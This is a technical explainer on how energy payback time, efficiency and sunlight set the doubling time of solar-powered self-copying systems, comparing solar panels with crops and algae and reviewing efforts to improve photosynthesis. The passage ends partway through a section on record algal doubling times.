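# Photosynthesis, solar panels and how fast a solar-powered system can double

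## The energy budget of a system that copies itself using sunlight

Photosynthesis and photovoltaics are the two most widespread ways of collecting sunlight. Plants, algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that photosynthesise) use light to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugars, then build more of themselves from those sugars. A solar panel, usually a sheet of silicon cells under glass, turns light directly into electricity. Panels can't copy themselves, but a factory running on their electricity can make more of them, so either kind of collector can power a system that grows on the energy it gathers.

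Solar panels convert sunlight much more efficiently than crops or algae do. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) estimates that crops store no more than about 1 percent of a year's sunlight, and microalgae (single-celled algae) in purpose-built tanks about 3 percent. Commercial silicon modules now convert just under 25 percent. However, a solar installation takes about a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026). Algae and duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double their mass in hours to days.

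The contrast matters to people who forecast how quickly an economy could double on solar power if AI systems and robots ran the mines and factories and built more robots and factories. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine 2025) models an economy in which robots build both solar panels and other robots. In this model, output per person can keep rising even without technical progress, provided that energy is productive enough at making more energy. Some forecasters cite algae and duckweed as evidence that the doubling time could be very short. The strength of that evidence depends on what sets the doubling time of each system. For a system that runs on sunlight, three quantities mostly determine the doubling time.

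### Sunlight, efficiency and embodied energy

Power is the rate at which energy is transferred. One watt is one joule per second, so a steady watt delivers 86,400 joules in a day. Solar engineers use separate terms for power and energy. In *Global Photovoltaic Power Potential by Country*, Suri, Betak and colleagues (2020) call the power of sunlight on a surface irradiance and the energy summed over a period irradiation, which they measure in kilowatt-hours per square metre. Insolation is the solar energy that reaches a square metre of ground over a stated time. Dividing it by that time gives the average power per square metre.

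A square metre facing a high sun in a clear sky receives about 1,000 W, the intensity at which manufacturers rate their panels. Night, cloud and low sun reduce the year-round, 24-hour average to about 170 W (14.7 megajoules, or MJ, per day) across the Earth's surface and about 200 W (17.3 MJ per day) at a sunny site. The sunniest regions are the dry tropics and subtropics, including Arabia, Australia and much of northern and southern Africa. The equatorial belt receives less because it is often cloudy. Payback times have to be calculated from the average, since using the 1,000 W peak for a sunny site would give a fifth of the correct value.

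Efficiency is useful energy out divided by sunlight in, but researchers measure it differently for solar panels and photosynthesis. A panel's efficiency is its electrical power divided by the power of the whole solar spectrum at peak intensity. Blankenship and colleagues note that a panel achieves about 95 percent of that rating averaged over a year. Photosynthetic efficiency is the chemical energy in a year's harvest of biomass divided by all the sunlight that fell on the same area. Some biologists divide instead by photosynthetically active radiation, the light between 400 and 700 nanometres that plants can use. These wavelengths carry a little under half the energy of sunlight, so their figures are about twice as high.

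The outputs also differ, because biomass stores energy and electric current does not. To compare them, Blankenship and colleagues assumed that the panel's current is used to split water into hydrogen, a fuel. An 18 percent module, typical in 2011, working at 95 percent of its rating through an 80 percent efficient electrolyser, stores about 14 percent of the sunlight's energy. Electrical mismatch between panel and electrolyser could cut that to 10 or 11 percent. The same calculation for a 25 percent module gives 19 percent, which narrows the panel's lead but still leaves it at roughly six times the yearly figure for microalgae.

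Embodied energy is the total energy used to make something from raw materials. For a solar installation, it includes refining the silicon, melting the glass, and smelting the metal for frames and mountings. Analysts have to decide which steps to count, and Kessides and Wade (2010) warn in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure* that leaving out part of the supply chain can cause large systematic errors. *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2020), a consensus text from the International Energy Agency's solar power programme (IEA PVPS), aims in part to make these boundaries consistent.

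The accounting is simpler for algae because photosynthetic efficiency includes only the energy that ends up in biomass, so the energy used to run and build the cells is already subtracted. The embodied energy to use with this efficiency is the chemical energy of the biomass, roughly 20 MJ per dry kilogram.

### From payback time to doubling time

Consider one square metre of collector. Sunlight reaches it at an average power S, the collector turns a fraction η of that into usable energy, and so it delivers η × S. If making it took an amount of energy e, the energy payback time T is how long the deliveries take to add up to e:

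T = e / (η × S)

Now let a system own an area A of these collectors and spend everything they deliver on making more. Over a short time dt it gathers η × S × A × dt. Each new square metre costs e, so the area grows by that amount divided by e. The rate of growth is therefore

dA/dt = (η × S / e) × A = A / T

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, and here the solution is A(t) = A₀ × exp(t/T), where A₀ is the starting area. Growth per unit of what already exists is 1/T. Biologists call the same quantity, measured on the mass of a culture or a plant, the specific growth rate, and usually state it per day. The area has doubled when exp(t/T) equals 2, which happens at

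doubling time = T × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × T

This is the solar-limited doubling time, the shortest that the energy supply allows for a system running only on sunlight. It is shorter than the payback time because new collectors start supplying energy before the old ones have produced as much as it took to build them. A system that stored all its output and then built the copies all at once would need the full T.

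Suppose a panel takes 100 MJ to make and yields 10 MJ a day. It gathers the energy needed to make another panel in 10 days, so if all the energy goes into new panels, the growth rate is 0.1 per day and the doubling time is 6.9 days. In whole-day steps, 100 panels gather 1,000 MJ on the first day, enough to make 10 more. The next day, 110 panels gather enough to make 11. By the end of the seventh day there are about 195 panels.

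The formula also accounts for the gap between algae and panels. At a site with average sunlight of 200 W per square metre, a panel that delivers 20 percent of that energy produces about 3.5 MJ per square metre per day. If its payback time is one year, its embodied energy is about 1,260 MJ per square metre. In a pond at the same site, 100 grams of dry algae per square metre contain about 2 MJ. At 3 percent efficiency, the algae store 0.52 MJ a day, so they take just under 4 days to store as much energy as they contain and could double in 2.7 days. The panel is nearly seven times as efficient but takes about 630 times as much energy to make, so its payback time is more than 90 times as long.

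Efficiency is thus one of three terms, and among real panels it often doesn't determine which type has the shortest energy payback time. The meta-analysis *Energy payback time (EPBT) and energy return on energy invested (EROI)* (2015) compared five types of panel after adjusting published studies to the same sunlight, 1,700 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year, or an average of 194 W per square metre. Monocrystalline silicon had the highest efficiency, 13.0 percent, but also the longest average payback time, 4.1 years. Amorphous silicon, a thin film with an efficiency of only 6.3 percent, had a shorter payback time than either kind of crystalline silicon. Cadmium telluride, another thin film, had an efficiency of 10.9 percent and the shortest average payback time, 1.0 years. The underlying studies date from 2000 to 2013, and today's panels are much better, but the ranking arose because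 embodied energy varied more between types than efficiency did, and that reason still holds.

Location affects payback time through S. According to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), researchers at Fraunhofer ISE, the German solar institute, calculated that the same 19.9 percent module has an energy payback time of 0.44 years on a roof in India and 1.42 years in Canada. Sunshine probably explains only part of this threefold gap. Many published payback times credit each unit of solar electricity with the fuel that the local grid would have burned to supply it, so an inefficient grid makes the payback look shorter. That convention suits comparisons of fuel savings, but a system that runs on its own panels has only the electricity they deliver, so its e and η × S must count the same kind of energy.

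### What the formula leaves out

A growth rate of 1/T presumes that all the output goes into new collectors, that these start work at once, and that they never wear out. Kessides and Wade drop all three assumptions. In their model a fraction f of the net output goes into new plant, construction takes an average time b, and plants last an average time L. Their solution for the growth rate g rearranges to

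(g + 1/L) × (1 + g × b) = f / T

The 1/L stands for replacing worn-out collectors. The factor 1 + g × b reflects the energy tied up in collectors that are still under construction, and it weighs more heavily the faster the system grows. With f = 1, instant construction and endless life, the equation reduces to g = 1/T. Applied to the panel that pays back in 10 days, it gives:

| Change to the simple case | Growth rate per day | Doubling time |
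|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 6.9 days |
| Panels last one year | 0.097 | 7.1 days |
| Construction takes 10 days on average | 0.062 | 11.2 days |
| Half the output goes to other uses | 0.050 | 13.9 days |
| All three changes | 0.034 | 20.1 days |

Lifetime has little effect on the doubling time if it is many times the payback time, whereas a construction time equal to the payback time adds more than 60 percent to the doubling time. The better-known measure of net energy, the energy return on investment (lifetime output divided by the energy invested), can therefore be a misleading guide to doubling time. A panel with a payback time of one year and a lifetime of 20 years returns about 20 times the energy invested in it, as does a film with a payback time of 2 days and a lifetime of 40 days. By the equation above, with all output reinvested and instant construction, the panel doubles in about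 nine months and the film in a day and a half.

Factories slow growth in much the same way as construction delays. Building a panel factory takes energy, and a system that doubles its panels must double its factories too. Let k be the number of days a factory must run before the embodied energy of the panels it has made equals its own. If panel production grows at rate g, building the additional factories multiplies the energy needed per panel by 1 + g × k. A factory with a k of 10 days therefore slows the example exactly as much as 10 days of construction would. In a slowly growing industry, g × k is close to zero because the energy used to build each factory is spread over decades of output. Ordinary payback studies can safely ignore this term, but a forecast of doubling within weeks has to include it.

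Batteries, backup plants and power lines also take energy to make. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) cites payback times of 0.9 to 1.1 years for modern installations, but argues that the energy balance changes fundamentally once it includes the storage, backup and grid connections needed for a reliable supply. In the formula, storage raises e, because building it takes energy, and lowers the effective η, because some of the energy that passes through it is lost.

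An industry can grow faster than its own energy output allows if it draws on other sources. Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, define a critical growth rate at which a fleet of generators yields no net energy. In the simple model above, that rate is 1/T, and a fleet that grows faster is a net consumer of energy. The solar industry seems to have spent some years as a net consumer. Golden (2013), in *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, described a Stanford study which found that the electricity from all installed panels had probably only just overtaken the energy used for the industry's growth. Most of the energy for the build-up since 2000 had come from fossil fuels. The industry now has more energy to spare. Philipps and Warmuth give the market's growth as about 27 percent a year, and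 at a payback time of one year, a fleet growing at that rate would use about a quarter of its output to expand. Solar power's past growth is therefore poor evidence of how fast it could grow on its own energy alone.

Energy does not always limit how fast a system can copy itself. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, distinguish organisms whose growth is limited by how fast they can harvest energy from those limited by the speed of their own chemistry. The gut bacterium *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes in a rich broth, where its growth depends on how fast it can assemble proteins. Bacteria in the deep-sea crust, where energy is scarce, may take years. When energy is the limit, the doubling time is roughly the time it takes to collect the energy for a copy, and the payback formula describes it well. When the cell's chemistry is the limit,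 the doubling time is longer than the formula gives. The same may be true of a sparse algal culture in bright light, or of an industry short of machine tools or chips.

Finally, the derivation assumes that each new square metre of collector can be placed on a square metre of unshaded ground. While that is true, the energy collected rises in proportion to the system's size. Once the unshaded ground runs out, a larger system collects no more light, and exponential growth on sunlight stops regardless of the payback time.

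## Where photosynthesis loses the energy of sunlight

Microalgae store only about 3 percent of the energy in a year's sunlight, and crops store less. Physics accounts for much of the loss. More than half of the energy in sunlight lies at wavelengths that chlorophyll can't use, and no photochemical process can turn all of the rest into work. The chemistry that turns carbon dioxide (CO2) into sugar loses more energy, and this chemistry differs between kinds of plant. Leaves also lose energy in bright light, because they absorb more than they can process.

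Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculated the smallest possible energy loss at each step. They started with 100 units of sunlight energy falling on a leaf at 30 °C, in air with 387 parts per million (ppm) of CO2, the concentration in 2009.

### The loss chain

Of every 100 units of energy in sunlight, 51.3 lie outside photosynthetically active radiation (PAR). Most of this is infrared, whose photons (packets of light energy) carry too little energy for chlorophyll to use. Silicon, by comparison, absorbs light at wavelengths up to nearly 1,200 nanometres. A healthy leaf then reflects or lets through about a tenth of the remaining 48.7 units, much of it green light, which chlorophyll absorbs weakly.

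Energy is also lost inside the chlorophyll molecule. A blue photon at 400 nanometres carries 75 percent more energy than a red one at 700, but chlorophyll that has absorbed a blue photon drops almost at once to the energy level a red photon would have reached. The difference becomes heat, a loss of 6.6 units. Another 13.8 units are lost because thermodynamics limits chemical work to 63 percent of a red photon's energy.

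That leaves 23.4 units before the plant has made any sugar. (The paper's diagram shows 26.0 at this stage, but its other figures fit 23.4.) The losses up to this point are the same for all crops, but the later ones depend on whether the plant uses C3 or C4 photosynthesis, two versions of the chemistry that fixes CO2.

| Step | Lost, C3 | Left, C3 | Lost, C4 | Left, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light outside 400–700 nm | 51.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
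| Reflection and transmission | 4.9 | 43.8 | 4.9 | 43.8 |
| Photochemical loss (excess photon energy) | 6.6 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Thermodynamic limit | 13.8 | 23.4 | 13.8 | 23.4 |
| Sugar synthesis | 10.8 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| Photorespiration | 6.1 | 6.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Respiration | 1.9 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

The theoretical maximum is therefore 4.6 percent of all sunlight for C3 plants and 6.0 percent for C4 plants, or 9.4 and 12.3 percent of PAR alone.

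### Counting photons in C3 and C4 plants

Plants use eight photons to fix one molecule of CO2 into sugar. They first use light to make two energy carriers: NADPH, which supplies electrons, and ATP, which supplies energy in small portions. Fixing one CO2 takes two NADPH and three ATP. Each NADPH needs two electrons, which the plant takes from water. Moving each electron from water to NADPH takes two photons, one at each of two protein complexes called photosystems. One NADPH therefore takes four photons, and the two NADPH needed for each CO2 take eight.

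The same eight photons supply the ATP. As the electrons move, they drive 12 protons across a membrane. The enzyme that makes ATP needs four protons for each molecule, so this yields three ATP, exactly the number needed. The eight photons provide 874 kilojoules of usable work per mole of CO2, of which the sugar stores 477. The difference is the 10.8 units in the table.

Eight photons per CO2 is a minimum, and Blankenship and colleagues cite laboratory measurements of 9 to 10 under the best conditions. C3 plants lose more energy through a side reaction of Rubisco, the enzyme that attaches CO2 to a five-carbon sugar. Rubisco also attaches oxygen to the same sugar, and air contains hundreds of times as much oxygen as CO2. The reaction with oxygen yields a by-product that inhibits photosynthesis. In photorespiration, the plant turns the by-product back into something useful, but this uses ATP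 and NADPH and releases some of the CO2 that the plant had already fixed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this takes about nine photons each time Rubisco takes up oxygen. Averaged over all the carbon a leaf fixes at 25 °C, photorespiration raises the requirement from 8 photons per CO2 to about 13. The loss increases with temperature, because CO2 becomes less soluble faster than oxygen does and Rubisco becomes less selective for CO2. At 30 °C, the temperature used in the loss chain, the 6.5 units that remain correspond to 15 or 16 photons per CO2.

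C3 plants, which include rice, wheat, potatoes, legumes and all tree crops, are named after the three-carbon molecule that Rubisco makes first. C4 plants, such as maize, sorghum, sugarcane and the tall grass *Miscanthus*, first use a different enzyme to bind CO2 into a four-carbon acid. The acid moves to an inner ring of cells and releases its CO2 there, at a high enough concentration to keep most oxygen away from Rubisco. This pump uses two extra ATP per CO2. Making that ATP takes four more photons, so a C4 plant needs 12 photons per CO2.

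At 25 °C the difference is thus small, 12 photons versus about 13. It grows in hot weather and shrinks as CO2 builds up in the air, because extra CO2 suppresses photorespiration without a pump. According to *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008), an earlier paper by Zhu, Long and Ort, the C4 advantage disappears as CO2 nears 700 ppm.

The last loss is respiration, in which plants burn part of their sugar to power growth and repair. Zhu and colleagues assumed that plants burn 30 percent of it, the least they thought possible without harming growth. Measured shares for major crops range from 30 to 60 percent. At 60 percent, the maximum efficiency of C3 plants would fall from 4.6 to 2.6 percent.

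A separate calculation suggests that real leaves can't quite reach these maxima even in dim light. Yin and Struik (2015), in *Constraints to the potential efficiency of converting solar radiation into phytoenergy*, also allowed for photosystems that waste some photons and for electrons used for other work, such as processing nitrate. They calculated efficiencies before respiration of 6.0 percent for C3 leaves at 25 °C and 5.4 percent at 30 °C, and 6.3 percent for C4 leaves. If respiration uses 30 percent of that energy, about 4 percent remains for both types. In their account, most of the C4 advantage appears only in strong light.

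### Light saturation

The loss chain describes a leaf that uses every photon it absorbs, and leaves come close to this only in dim light. Zhu and colleagues report that a leaf uses more than 80 percent of the photons it absorbs in dim light, but may use as little as 25 percent at half of full sunlight and under 10 percent in full sunlight. Absorption rises in proportion to the light, but Rubisco is a slow enzyme, and the reactions that supply it with CO2 and sugar also have maximum rates. Once they reach those rates, more light doesn't increase growth. For C3 crops, Slattery and Ort (2021), in *Photosynthetic Efficiency Improvement*, put this saturation point at about a quarter of the sunlight on a cloudless summer day.

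Plant physiologists describe the response with a curve that climbs in a straight line and then bends over to a plateau:

A = [φI + P − √((φI + P)² − 4θφIP)] / 2θ

Here A is the leaf's uptake of CO2, I the number of photons that arrive, φ the CO2 fixed per photon in dim light, P the uptake at the plateau, and θ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how sharply the curve bends. Yin and Struik's figures for a C3 crop leaf give a φ of about 0.055 for arriving photons and a plateau of 27 micromoles of CO2 per square metre per second. With θ at 0.8, the formula gives the following values, before the leaf's respiration:

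| Sunlight on the leaf (W per m²) | CO2 uptake (micromoles per m² per second) | Share of all sunlight stored as sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 4.7% |
| 250 | 18.8 | 3.6% |
| 500 | 23.5 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 25.5 | 1.2% |

Ten times as much light yields only 2.6 times as much sugar. A C4 leaf with a plateau of 40, also from Yin and Struik, stores about 1.7 percent of the sunlight's energy at 1,000 W. It stores only slightly more than the C3 leaf at 100 W but over 40 percent more in full sun, which helps explain why so many C4 crops come from hot, bright places.

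Light that a leaf can't use can also damage its photosystems, so the leaf gets rid of the surplus energy as heat. This protection starts quickly in the sun but stops slowly when a cloud or another leaf casts a shadow, so the leaf keeps wasting light it could now use. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding from the sun*, note that in early models the loss was up to 30 percent of a crop's CO2 uptake.

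A field of plants does better than a single flat leaf because light that passes the top leaves reaches lower ones, where photosynthesis is more efficient. But a dense crop has five or six square metres of leaf over each square metre of ground, so its top leaves still receive far more light than they can use while its bottom leaves are in near darkness. Long and colleagues point out that the ancestors of most food crops grew as scattered plants in dry, poor soils, with most of their leaves in full sun. Farmers now grow these sun-adapted plants so close together that most of their leaves are in shade.

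### What crops and algae achieve

Published efficiencies for crops range from under 1 percent to nearly 8 percent, mostly because some researchers count all the sunlight that falls on a field over a year and others count only the PAR that the plants intercepted while growing. Measured against all sunlight, efficiency is 1 percent or less over a year but reaches 3.5 percent for C3 plants and 4.3 percent for C4 plants during short periods of rapid growth, according to Blankenship and colleagues. Those peaks are about three-quarters of the theoretical maxima.

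Those peak figures are probably the upper end of what fields can do. Zhu and colleagues cite lower short-term maxima, 2.9 percent for C3 crops and 4.2 percent for C4, from a reassessment by the environmental physicist John Monteith. These are percentages of PAR, and as percentages of all sunlight they would be about half as large.

Over a season, a modern soybean crop in Illinois intercepted 89 percent of the PAR that reached the field, which left little room to improve interception. The plants turned 3.2 percent of the intercepted PAR into biomass, which Zhu and colleagues convert to about 1.5 percent of all sunlight, and put 60 percent of that biomass energy into the seeds. Raising the CO2 in the open air of neighbouring plots from 380 to 550 ppm increased leaf photosynthesis by 23 percent, conversion efficiency by 19 percent and seed yield by 15 percent. Faster leaf photosynthesis can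 therefore raise yields in a real field, although some of the gain is lost before harvest.

The broadest evidence comes from *Photosynthetic energy conversion efficiency* (2015), in which Slattery and Ort pooled 164 studies of crops grown without much stress. Efficiency, as a share of absorbed PAR, averaged 2.8 to 3.5 percent in legumes such as soybean, 3.6 to 4.1 in other C3 crops, 4.6 to 4.9 in C4 food crops, and 4.9 to 6.6 in crops grown for biofuel. Where breeding had improved efficiency at all, the gain was under 0.7 percent a year.

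The best perennial grasses convert 7.8 percent of the PAR they intercept into biomass, or about 3.8 percent of all the sunlight they intercept. *Echinochloa polystachya*, a C4 grass of the Amazon, reached this efficiency over a year, and *Miscanthus* reached it over a growing season at 52 degrees north. Such grasses also keep the ground covered for longer. In the American Midwest, *Miscanthus* converted light no more efficiently than maize but produced 60 percent more biomass, because its canopy closed four weeks earlier and stayed closed for four weeks after the maize had withered.

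Bare ground thus explains much of the gap between a crop's efficiency at the peak of growth and over a year, since the field stores nothing outside the growing season. Yin and Struik estimate that an annual C3 crop loses about a quarter of its potential within the season because its leaves don't yet cover the soil or have begun to die. In their model, well-managed C3 crops store 2.2 percent of all sunlight over the season, and C4 crops store 3.0 percent. They think breeding could raise these to 3.6 and 4.1 percent.

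| Organism and period | Published efficiency | Basis | Share of all sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crops, whole year | up to 1% | All sunlight | up to 1% |
| Soybean, one season | 3.2% | Intercepted PAR | about 1.5% |
| C3 legumes, 164-study survey | 2.8–3.5% | Absorbed PAR | about 1.2–1.5% |
| Other C3 crops, survey | 3.6–4.1% | Absorbed PAR | about 1.6–1.8% |
| C4 food crops, survey | 4.6–4.9% | Absorbed PAR | about 2.0–2.1% |
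| Biofuel crops, survey | 4.9–6.6% | Absorbed PAR | about 2.1–2.9% |
| Best C4 grasses, season or year | 7.8% | Intercepted PAR | about 3.8% |
| Crops in rapid growth | 3.5% (C3), 4.3% (C4) | All sunlight | 3.5%, 4.3% |
| Microalgae in bioreactors, whole year | 3% | All sunlight | 3% |
| Microalgae in bioreactors, briefly | 5–7% | All sunlight | 5–7% |

The last column multiplies the survey's figures by 0.44, because a full canopy absorbs about 90 percent of PAR and PAR makes up 48.7 percent of sunlight. The true share is lower for crops that leave part of the ground bare.

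Microalgae in closed, bubbled vessels do better than typical crops on both timescales. Their yearly efficiency is 3 percent, which rises to "perhaps" 5 to 7 percent, according to Blankenship and colleagues, in short periods when neither light nor the supply of gas limits the cells. Algae do better partly because a tank stays full of cells between harvests, so it loses no light to bare soil, and because they have no season of flowering and dying. Many algae also limit photorespiration by concentrating CO2 around Rubisco inside a single cell. Operators can add more CO2 by bubbling in exhaust gas from a power station, which is about 10 percent CO2 and suppresses photorespiration almost completely.

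That last point also explains how algae can briefly reach 7 percent when the theoretical maximum for C4 plants is 6.0. C3 plants lose energy to photorespiration and C4 plants spend it on their CO2 pump, but algae in CO2-rich water avoid at least part of both losses. Without photorespiration, 12.6 of the 100 units remain after sugar synthesis, and subtracting 30 percent of that for respiration gives a maximum of 8.8 percent, well above the algal record. These figures leave out the energy used to mix the water and deliver the gas, which a self-sufficient system would have to supply. The algae's margin over the best plants is also modest, since the two record grasses stored a larger share of the light they intercepted than the algae did over a year.

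### Attempts to reduce the losses

Field trials over the past ten years have shown gains from several kinds of genetic change to photosynthesis in crops. Many plant scientists had doubted this was possible because they thought evolution and breeding had already optimized photosynthesis. The sizes of the gains are less certain, and results from glasshouses and growth chambers have often not carried over to fields.

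**Photorespiration.** When Rubisco reacts with oxygen, it makes a harmful by-product that becomes glycolate, a two-carbon acid. The plant normally sends glycolate out of the chloroplast (the compartment where photosynthesis happens) for a long repair process in other parts of the cell. Most of the field evidence concerns bypasses, which are small sets of added enzymes that break glycolate down inside the chloroplast. Any CO2 this releases is next to Rubisco, which can fix it again.

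Meacham‐Hensold, Jeong and colleagues (2025) review the trials in *Shortcutting photorespiration*. In tobacco grown in the glasshouse, three bypass designs produced maximum biomass gains of 13 to 23 percent. Over two seasons in the field, only one of them raised biomass significantly, by up to 24 percent. In potato, the same design raised tuber weight by 9.5 percent in a mild season and by 30 percent in a season with two heatwaves. This fits the theory, because heat increases photorespiration. In rice, the design raised grain yield by up to 35 percent.

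Lin, Long and colleagues (2025) ran the widest geographical test, described in *Synthetic photorespiratory bypass more stably increases potato yield per plant*. They gave potatoes three enzymes that turn glycolate entirely into CO2, and grew the plants at sites across China from Guangzhou in the far south to Inner Mongolia. Yield per plant rose by 21 to 69 percent in normal conditions and by 13 to 30 percent in long spells of rain and poor light. Gains were larger in the sunnier north. Leaf photosynthesis rose by only 10 to 18 percent, and photorespiration fell by 7 to 12 percent. The same bypass in rice had raised yields by 7 to 27 percent in spring but cut them by 13 to 16 percent in autumn, because the plants set fewer seeds. Potatoes avoid this problem because they don't need pollination to make tubers.

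A computer model of a soybean canopy by Long and colleagues predicts that a bypass would raise a day's carbon uptake by only 9 percent, yet average gains in the field were 22 percent in tobacco biomass and about 30 percent in potato and rice yields. They suggest that extra sugar early in the season builds more leaves and storage organs, so that small daily gains accumulate. The energy use is harder to explain. On paper, designs that turn all the glycolate into CO2 should waste more energy than the plant's own pathway. They need about 7.4 to 8 ATP each time Rubisco takes up oxygen, including the ATP used to fix the released CO2 again, whereas the plant's own pathway needs 5. Meacham‐Hensold and colleagues suggest that some carbon leaves the bypass early and feeds other processes, but the mechanism remains unclear.

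Most of the trials also used small plots at one site, and small trials that find a significant effect tend to overstate it. Measurements per plant can exaggerate the benefit to a field, because a larger plant takes light from its neighbours. If a 20 to 30 percent gain held per square metre, soybean's efficiency would rise from 1.5 percent of sunlight to between 1.8 and 2.0 percent.

**Saturation.** Several hundred pigment molecules, called an antenna, feed light to each site where the chemistry starts. In full sun they absorb far more than the site can use, and Blankenship and colleagues note that leaves may have to discard up to 80 percent of the energy they absorb. Large antennae probably still benefit an individual plant by helping it shade its competitors. A crop or an algal culture would do better with smaller ones, which let light through to the cells below. Researchers were already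 shrinking the antennae of algae when Blankenship and colleagues published their review in 2011, but the review does not report a gain in yield. In 2025, Long and colleagues still list paler upper leaves as a possible approach for crops, and none of the field gains they tabulate comes from it.

Changing the shape of plants has raised yields in the field. Sorghum with more upright leaves, which share light more evenly, produced 27 percent more biomass, and soybean with narrower leaves yielded 7 percent more seed. Researchers have also made leaves return to normal faster after shedding surplus energy as heat. This raised biomass by 18 percent in tobacco and seed yield by 16 percent in soybean, both in the field. Unusually, the approach did worse indoors, where it failed to improve growth in potato and thale cress (*Arabidopsis*, a small weed that is the standard laboratory plant) in glasshouses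 or under artificial light.

**Slow chemistry.** Rice with extra Rubisco yielded 8 percent more grain in a field trial, and sorghum gained 15 percent in biomass. Speeding up the reactions that regenerate Rubisco's five-carbon sugar raised tobacco biomass by nearly 40 percent. These changes involve only a few genes. Giving C3 crops a way to concentrate CO2 would be a much bigger task, but the model predicts much larger gains of 49 percent from C4 photosynthesis and 68 to 82 percent from the structures that cyanobacteria and algae use. International consortia have worked on C4 rice for over 25 years without producing a fully working version. Biologists have assembled the cyanobacterial structures inside tobacco chloroplasts, but the pumps that would fill them with CO2 don't yet improve growth. Long and colleagues expect at least one of these systems to succeed in a crop field trial within ten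 years.

**Unused wavelengths.** Some cyanobacteria have chlorophylls that absorb light out to almost 800 nanometres. In a simulation of a soybean crop over a whole season, adding them raised carbon uptake by 26 percent, but nobody has yet put them into a crop. Blankenship and colleagues describe a more radical change, replacing one of the two photosystems with a bacterial version that absorbs out to about 1,100 nanometres. The two photosystems could then use different parts of the spectrum. They now compete for the same light, which the researchers say cuts efficiency nearly in half compared with a system that divides the spectrum.

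Some of these gains should add up. In the soybean model, combining six changes that have each worked in a field trial raises carbon uptake by 52 percent. If a real crop achieved the same, a field at 1.5 percent efficiency would reach about 2.3 percent, still far below solar panels. By the payback formula, that would shorten the doubling time by a third.

### New ways of fixing carbon

In 2025 Lu and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had added a second carbon-fixing cycle, the malyl-CoA–glycerate (McG) cycle, to thale cress. Six foreign enzymes in the chloroplast convert both of Rubisco's products, the useful one and the glycolate, into acetyl-CoA, the starting material for fats (Zhao, Hao and Chen, 2026, *Endowing plants with a dual-cycle heart to boost CO2 fixation*). Plants normally release CO2 when they make acetyl-CoA from Rubisco's useful product. The new cycle captures an extra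 CO2 instead, and it processes glycolate without losing carbon.

The engineered plants took up CO2 at twice the normal rate, weighed about three times as much and produced three times as many seeds, without a longer life cycle. Storage fat in their leaves rose from 0.015 to 3.0 milligrams per gram. Lu and colleagues built incomplete versions of the cycle and removed one enzyme, and found that converting glycolate accounted for most of the extra growth.

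The threefold gain in weight doesn't mean that efficiency tripled, because the plants also had more leaves and higher levels of cytokinins, hormones that promote growth. An isolated seedling with more leaves catches more light, and the benefit compounds as it grows. A closed crop canopy already intercepts about 90 percent of the PAR that reaches it, so it could gain little from extra leaf area, and any gain would come mostly from faster CO2 uptake per leaf. The doubled rate of CO2 uptake therefore matters more for a field, but it still needs testing in one. Zhao and colleagues describe the transfer to rice or wheat as the remaining challenge.

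Other new cycles are at an earlier stage. Long and colleagues report that one cycle, run in a test tube with 17 enzymes, was about five times as efficient as the natural cycle. But plants depend on the natural cycle to make nearly all their materials, and replacing it would be a far larger job than any other change Long and colleagues list. The tartronyl-CoA pathway uses an enzyme that doesn't exist in nature to turn photorespiration from a source of CO2 into a way of capturing it, according to *The Chemistry of CO2 Conversion*, a 2026 review. *In vitro demonstration and in planta characterization of a condensed, reverse TCA* (Wilson, Smith-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes moving another cycle from the test tube into a plant, the oilseed camelina. That cycle was inspired by bacteria that live without oxygen.

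The review *Not just Rubisco* (2026) counts more than 30 synthetic carbon-fixing pathways designed on computers, most of them still untested in living organisms. Another 2026 review, *Engineering and Biological Mechanisms of Microalgal CO2 Fixation*, finds that most such pathways have worked only in test tubes or in organisms that don't photosynthesise, and suggests treating them for now as a supplement to Rubisco.

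| Change | Plant | Glasshouse or laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorespiration bypass, three designs | Tobacco | Biomass up by as much as 13–23% | One design worked: biomass up by as much as 24% |
| Same successful design | Potato | – | Tubers up 9.5% (mild season), 30% (heatwaves) |
| Bypass that turns all glycolate into CO2 | Potato | – | Yield per plant up 21–69% |
| Bypass | Poplar | Biomass up by as much as 53% in five months | Trials under way |
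| Faster end to heat-shedding | Soybean | – | Seed yield up 16% |
| Faster end to heat-shedding | Potato, thale cress | No gain in growth or yield | – |
| Second carbon-fixing cycle (McG) | Thale cress | Weight and seed yield about tripled | Not yet tested in crops |

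## How fast algae and plants double, and why crowding slows them

Algae and plants can double quickly even at low efficiency, because the doubling time also depends on how much biomass there is to copy. Light that doubles a few grams of algae in hours would add only a fraction of a percent to a field of tall maize. Published doubling times are therefore hard to interpret without their conditions, especially how crowded the cells or plants were.

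### Record doubling times

The fastest single cells double in a tenth of a day or less, and nearly all plants take longer than a day. People often give a figure of about a day for algae and duckweed.

The shortest doubling times come from cells in warm, bright water with extra CO2. In experiments published in 2015, the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* UTEX 2973 doubled in 1.9 hours at 41 °C, under constant artificial light and in air with 3 percent CO2, about 75 times the atmospheric level. Ungerer, Lin and colleagues cut this to 1.5 hours with brighter light and more CO2 (*Adjustments to Photosystem Stoichiometry and Electron Transfer Proteins Are Key*, 2018).

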